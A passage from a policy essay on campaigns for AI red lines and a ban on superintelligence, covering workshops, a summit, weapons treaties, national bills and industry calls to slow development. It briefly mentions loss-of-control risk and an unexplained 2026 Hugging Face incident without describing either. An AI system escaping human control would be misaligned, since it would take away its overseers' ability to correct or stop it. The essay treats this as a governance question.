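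The organisers endorse neither example, nor any other specific red line, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them attract signatories who would have disagreed over a list, but it postpones the hardest part, which is agreeing on the lines. They report that six kinds of risk, including loss of control, came up independently at each of their workshops. That is encouraging but weak evidence of governments' views, because people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour having them.

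Transformer predicted in September 2025 that the call was unlikely to produce concrete rules, largely because of American opposition. The organisers had suggested that states endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration contained none. By early December 2026, less than a month before the organisers' deadline, governments had not agreed on the enforceable red lines the call sought.

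Supporters of red lines reply that rival states have agreed to such limits before. They cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The chemical weapons treaty led to the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. These treaties show that states can cooperate despite distrust, but they are weaker evidence that governments will act early on superintelligence. The world had already seen what nuclear and chemical weapons do, and few people expected those weapons to cure diseases or create wealth.

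In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published on the day of the Security Council meeting, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Governments' response to the incidents of 2026 supports this. If the Hugging Face attack led only to calls for more control, a somewhat larger incident might do the same, and there may never be one that is serious enough to change their minds but no worse.

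Miotti (2026) expects governments to agree to a ban, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that a technology nobody can control would strip every state of its sovereignty, and that Britain should ban it at home before building a coalition for a global ban.

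The weak point is the word "uncontrollable". A government can sincerely oppose uncontrollable AI and still expect that its own companies' superintelligence would be controllable, or at least more so than a rival's. The declarations of autumn 2026 are ambiguous in the same way, because their signatories demand human control without deciding who must prove that it exists. Campaigners therefore need to persuade governments of a factual claim, that nobody can yet control a superintelligence. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute say in their letter that they see no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. That letter is more useful to campaigners than any appeal to common interest.

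National laws could come before an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in both the United States and Britain. A national law doesn't need other countries to agree, and it would force lawmakers to test a definition of superintelligence in practice. In *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) calls for every country to require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it, and again before they release it. Countries without a frontier developer could still threaten to exclude companies from their markets, and the threat would be stronger if large economies joined in.

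Some people in the AI industry are asking for help slowing down. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they might be close to automating AI research. Clarke calls their request to the US government vague, and it is, but it is evidence that the industry isn't united against limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with systems for verifying what frontier models can do. A company that might face a ban has an interest in narrow agreements. But governments would need the same verification systems to enforce a limit on superintelligence, so they could start building them before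 agreeing on the limit.
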